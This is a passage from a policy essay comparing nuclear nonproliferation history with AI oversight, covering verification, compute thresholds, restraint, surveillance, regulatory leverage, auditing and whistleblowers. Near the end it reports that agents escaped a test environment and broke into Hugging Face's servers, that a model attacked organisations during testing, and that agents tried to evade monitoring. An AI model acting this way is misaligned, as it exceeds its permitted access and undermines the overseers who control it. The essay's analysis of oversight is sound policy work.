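Nuclear negotiators had a similar dispute. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not say which number was enough, because the answer depended on how much uncertainty each government would tolerate. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

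Baker is more hopeful about protecting secrets. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid their design, and Baker thinks engineers could develop comparable protection for chips. But counting covered objects is easier than checking what a chip has computed. Daley wants monitoring systems that can separate proof of compliance from everything else, but says it is still conjecture whether they could do this against a hostile state. Until someone shows that they can, governments have more reason to resist inspections of AI than the nuclear precedent suggests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that physical access can often replace verification technology that does not exist yet, but Daley expects governments to fear that kind of access.

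### Copies and open models

Each bomb needs its own fissile material, which takes plant time to produce, but a trained AI model is a file that can be copied. Barnett puts the size of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A government that discovered a forbidden model could shut down the data centre but could never be sure that every copy was gone, whereas in Taiwan the Americans could make sure by removing the reactor's fuel. Daley therefore writes that a system which detects a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

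Klyman and Piliero add that AI has no clear line between civilian and military use. Their claim that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose overstates the contrast with nuclear technology, because reprocessing can recycle civilian reactor fuel. Still, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and they have no comparable measurement for telling a harmless AI model from a dangerous one.

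Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 these open-weight models have been an average of 4 months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

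If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model and an open model matches it within a year, a state can download the open model, and there would be no secret training run to find. Detection can therefore matter only for abilities that no open model has yet.

### How soon a project falls below the threshold

The physics of a bomb gives inspectors a fairly stable target. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon, though Baker reports that critics think a bomb could need only an eighth to a half of that. Unlike the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, the training compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls every year, because developers find better methods and data.

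Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives the latest broad estimate. Its best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Other estimates also vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of models from 2012 to 2023 in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses more recent models and suggests that the rate might be 60-fold a year.

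Suppose a project needs C FLOP today, the reporting threshold is L, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. The project drops to the threshold after

t = log(C/L) / log(r) years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so C = 10²⁶ is a reasonable starting point. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

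| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.7-fold | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

If the computation needed for a given result falls tenfold a year, a project that a government would have to report today could legally go unreported in a year, and it would also be harder to detect. If we assume for illustration that each H100 chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 29,000 of them would need 100 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Within six months, fewer than 10,000 chips could achieve the same result in the same time, and below that size satellite detection starts to fail.

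The example may exaggerate how far a project can shrink. Epoch AI warns that its estimate rests on sparse data, and that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one experiment it describes, replacing an older model design with a newer one cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6 at a small scale and 26 at a scale thirty times larger. Part of the fall in computing needs comes from training new models on the output of stronger ones, which works only if somebody has already built the stronger model.

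Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, but then they would have to monitor many more sites, including smaller ones. Barnett thinks a lasting limit would also need restrictions on research that makes training more efficient. A fixed threshold would still catch most attempts to go beyond the current frontier, since developers have increased the compute behind their leading models about fivefold a year. It would be much less useful against a state that wanted to repeat what others had done a year or two earlier.

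## What do the nuclear cases support in the design of AI oversight?

Several writers cite nuclear restraint as evidence that the world can hold back from dangerous AI. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that most governments decided against the bomb, and asks whether norms of precaution could form around AI systems that improve themselves. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, goes further in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), arguing that delaying advanced AI, or even giving it up, may be more feasible than people assume. As evidence, he lists many technologies that governments abandoned or delayed, including weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and "dozens of voluntarily cancelled" nuclear weapons programmes.

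The word "voluntarily" is too strong. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. A list that long almost certainly includes South Korea and Taiwan, which stopped under American threats. He accepts that the reasons for restraint are often hard to establish, and those he suggests include cost, infighting, treaty commitments and public pressure, but not discovery by a foreign power.

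Neither writer argues that dangerous actors can be restrained without surveillance. That conclusion is only implicit, and reaching it requires inferring that if most states that could build a bomb held back of their own accord, AI developers might do the same with nobody watching. Robichaud would probably reject that inference, because he also credits security guarantees, export controls and the threat of sanctions for nuclear restraint, and he notes that outsiders can find and observe large computing clusters.

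Others draw the opposite lesson from the same history. OpenAI's founders have called for something like an IAEA for the most advanced AI. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the NPT's first article as a precedent for its own. Under the draft treaty, only members could own chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

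### Critics of the comparison

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early control of new technologies, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy object that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, that it changes much faster than nuclear technology, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced a shared fear of it. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not very alike, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

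This defence is persuasive for those purposes, but it does not help predict how AI developers will behave. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so her sample probably over-represents people who find the comparison useful. Her four subject areas also do not cover why states that could build a bomb held back.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against the comparison on the grounds that export controls work only if a few suppliers have something that nobody else can get. Advanced chips nearly meet that condition, but smugglers have taken many to China, and Chinese firms may eventually make their own. The article adds that having even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. That difference would make enforcement harder, because a government may risk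 a crisis to stop a rival's first bomb but probably not to stop a model slightly better than the last one.

The article instead recommends modeling AI oversight on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They are good models for overseeing products that companies want to sell openly, but less useful for finding a project that a government wants to hide.

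Some critics also make nuclear technology sound easier to govern than it was. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI lacks the clear line that separates peaceful from military nuclear work. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich replies that governments had to negotiate that line, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay (Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*). States also adopted the controls they could agree on, even when stricter ones existed. The lack of an agreed line for AI today is therefore a weak reason to give up on drawing one.

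### Leaving restraint to developers

At least a third of the states whose nuclear efforts ended without a lasting arsenal, Switzerland among them, stopped for reasons unrelated to detection. A policy that relies on developers' own restraint exposes no national secrets to foreign inspectors and can work in laboratories too small for anyone to notice. Robichaud adds that weak rules can grow stronger, as nuclear controls did over three decades, after shocks such as India's 1974 test. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all expressed concern about safety, and a norm of restraint could start from that concern.

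But the states that stopped on their own mostly found the bomb too expensive, unpopular or unnecessary. AI companies want to build better models because they can sell them. According to Maas, governments found it easier to abandon a technology when it had no profitable uses along the way, one institution controlled it and the public disliked it. He finds these conditions weaker or absent in AI.

Voluntary restraint also has to be more complete for some AI risks than it was for nuclear weapons. Most states that could build nuclear weapons held back, and the world has so far survived the nine that did not. If one developer released a model that helped people make a pandemic virus, restraint by all the others would not prevent the harm.

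A company can also change its mind. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to keep the company's "model pause" in place until independent oversight existed.

### Targeted detection backed by leverage

Targeted detection has the best support in the nuclear record because it often worked on states already pursuing a weapon, the actors that oversight most needs to stop. American officials detected these efforts by watching a small number of sites, purchases and people.

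Frontier AI can be watched in a similar way as long as it needs huge data centres and chips from a few makers. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, distinguishes controlling the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any time, from controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. Export controls can limit how many organisations build the clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips that matter at the frontier, but they cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

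The weakness of this design is that detection does little without leverage, as Pakistan and North Korea showed. Detection also mostly just delays a program. In South Korea a delay was enough, because Park died and his successor wanted American approval. AI Frontiers makes the same point about chip controls, which give a country a temporary lead and leave it to decide how to use it. A delay in AI likewise helps only if governments or companies use it, for example to make the next models safer or to negotiate an agreement.

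### Watching everyone who uses AI

The agencies that uncovered nuclear programmes watched governments, suppliers and laboratories. The CIA recruited Chang Hsien-yi in Taiwan, but it did not need to monitor everyone who had studied physics. Even if every case of nuclear restraint had depended on detection, that would not by itself justify mass surveillance.

The argument for watching whole populations must therefore rest on a difference between AI and uranium. The philosopher Nick Bostrom provides one in a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Suppose anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A ban on physics research would fail because others would rediscover the secret, and nobody could confiscate all the world's glass and metal. Some people would destroy cities for money, revenge or curiosity. Bostrom thinks that even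 in an optimistic scenario, governments would rely on informants, frequent raids and continuous digital monitoring.

Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. Today states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation. A few people would also cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom argues that civilisation would need real-time surveillance everywhere to be ready for any invention that makes devastation this likely, and in some cases would need it before the invention appears.

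AI could create such a danger if it let small groups do what once required a state. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 states have a weapon and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is about 4 per cent a year. If a million people have the same ability and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it, that chance rises to 63 per cent. Even if nine in ten attempts were stopped, the chance of at least one successful attack would be nearly 10 per cent. Leverage over small groups would also be weaker, because some attackers would accept their own deaths, whereas Taiwan's government had American arms and fuel to lose.

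The nuclear record cannot refute this serious argument. Bostrom notes that no group other than a state is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon, so the record doesn't test how to restrain individuals who could build one. But he says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, and he accepts that narrower measures can give partial protection. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order instead of selling the machines that make it to anyone. That would mean monitoring a dangerous physical step, much as nuclear inspectors monitor enrichment, while leaving most AI users alone.

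It would also be hard for mass surveillance to cover all AI use. A company can monitor people who use its models through its own service, but not people who have downloaded an open model. Governments would have to monitor private computers as well, and would be tempted to use that access for other purposes.

Toner imagines uranium changing in the way AI does, so that each year a bomb needs less of it. At first inspectors could watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. She prefers to use the "adaptation buffer", the period between a dangerous ability first appearing in a frontier model and its spread to everyone. Governments could use that time to better defend power grids, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines.

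The buffer in Toner's plan may last only a few months, judging by how closely open models now follow closed ones, and few countries could overhaul their power grids that fast. Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly, and she still supports limited efforts to delay the spread of new abilities. She is also less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

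For now, the nuclear cases support targeted detection of frontier projects much better than they support the alternatives. If individuals gain the power to kill millions, governments will have a stronger argument for wider surveillance, but that argument will be based on the new danger rather than on the South Korean or Taiwanese cases.

### Who has leverage over AI developers?

No country has the leverage over both leading AI states that the United States had over Taiwan. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. If the two countries agree on limits, they will probably do so because each wants the other restrained, as the superpowers did when they cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that a broad AI agreement is unlikely until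 the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

Governments have more leverage over companies. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales and, according to The Next Web in August, restrict their access to the market. Losing European customers would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

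The first test of these powers concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 6 December it was still assessing their replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

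Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Act exempts research and that lawyers dispute whether the exemption covers these incidents. The NPT left a similar gap by protecting peaceful nuclear technology that can bring a state close to a bomb. If the exemption covers testing inside a company, the EU's powers will be weakest when a dangerous ability first appears.

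American law offers less leverage so far. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes three major bills before Congress that would each let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the bills had become law by early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

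### What developers get in return

Pressure worked better when the state also got something it wanted. Argentina and Brazil accepted inspections through ABACC, their joint agency, because each could then verify what the other was doing. Libya and Iran are warnings, since NATO later bombed Libya and the United States abandoned its deal with Iran.

A rival will also reject a deal that makes its inferior position permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues think this is why the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Some AI proposals therefore offer benefits as well as restrictions. Hatz describes one, "Chips for Peace", that would share the gains from AI among countries that regulate it and restrict supplies to those that do not take part.

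The leading states could also share safety technology. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero suggest looking for an equivalent in AI. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding found, Hatz reports, that sharing more complex safety technology takes a high degree of trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information.

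The most useful reassurance for companies may be that their competitors have to follow the same rules. Companies also need a reason to report their own failures. OpenAI and Anthropic now face possible investigations over incidents they disclosed. Regulators should still be able to punish the underlying failure, but unless they punish concealment more heavily, the next company may decide not to report its own.

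### Checking after the promise

Taiwan's promises held longer when physical changes and regular inspections backed them. Most current AI commitments lack such firm backing. Under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The auditors could therefore start work before those standards are set.

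The auditors' access will matter more than when they start. An auditor that a company hires and can dismiss may see as little as the American scientists saw when Israel guided them around Dimona. Outside testers at OpenAI already work under confidentiality and publication terms.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that new evidence showed a larger campaign by the agents to evade monitoring than OpenAI had disclosed. He also cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures. If those reports are right, OpenAI limited what auditors could examine, as Israel did with the visitors to Dimona. An independent body that chose the auditors and guaranteed their access would reduce this problem.

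Shared warnings could help too. In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies promised to alert one another to serious incidents. The Next Web reported that month that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Klyman and Piliero suggest a stronger model, the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which the American and Soviet navies had to announce dangerous manoeuvres in advance. An AI version could require notice before a large training run, since an alert sent only after an accident would be too late to prevent it.

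### How insiders can report

Chang's evidence helped the Americans overcome Taiwan's denials, but he had to flee his country to give it. Few AI employees would do the same, and a democracy should not ask them to. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter arguing that, without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account (Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024)). They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. About half of them signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other processes have failed.

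The problem arose again in October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with other companies (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

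Outsiders cannot yet judge who is right because OpenAI did not say what information the three researchers had mishandled. A company has good reason to protect secrets that rivals or spies could use. But if it alone decides which disclosures are improper, employees may stay silent about real dangers, and the three fear their dismissal has already had this effect. At the end of October, the House Democrats who wrote to Altman also asked him to protect whistleblowers.

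One solution is to let employees give confidential information to a government regulator, and to have someone outside the company decide whether they broke the rules. The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act could make this easier, since an employee could talk to one in the same building. The regulator would also need the power to act on the information. Chang's information led to a plant's closure because the United States could threaten Taiwan. METR, in contrast, could publish its findings about OpenAI but could not order the company to change anything.
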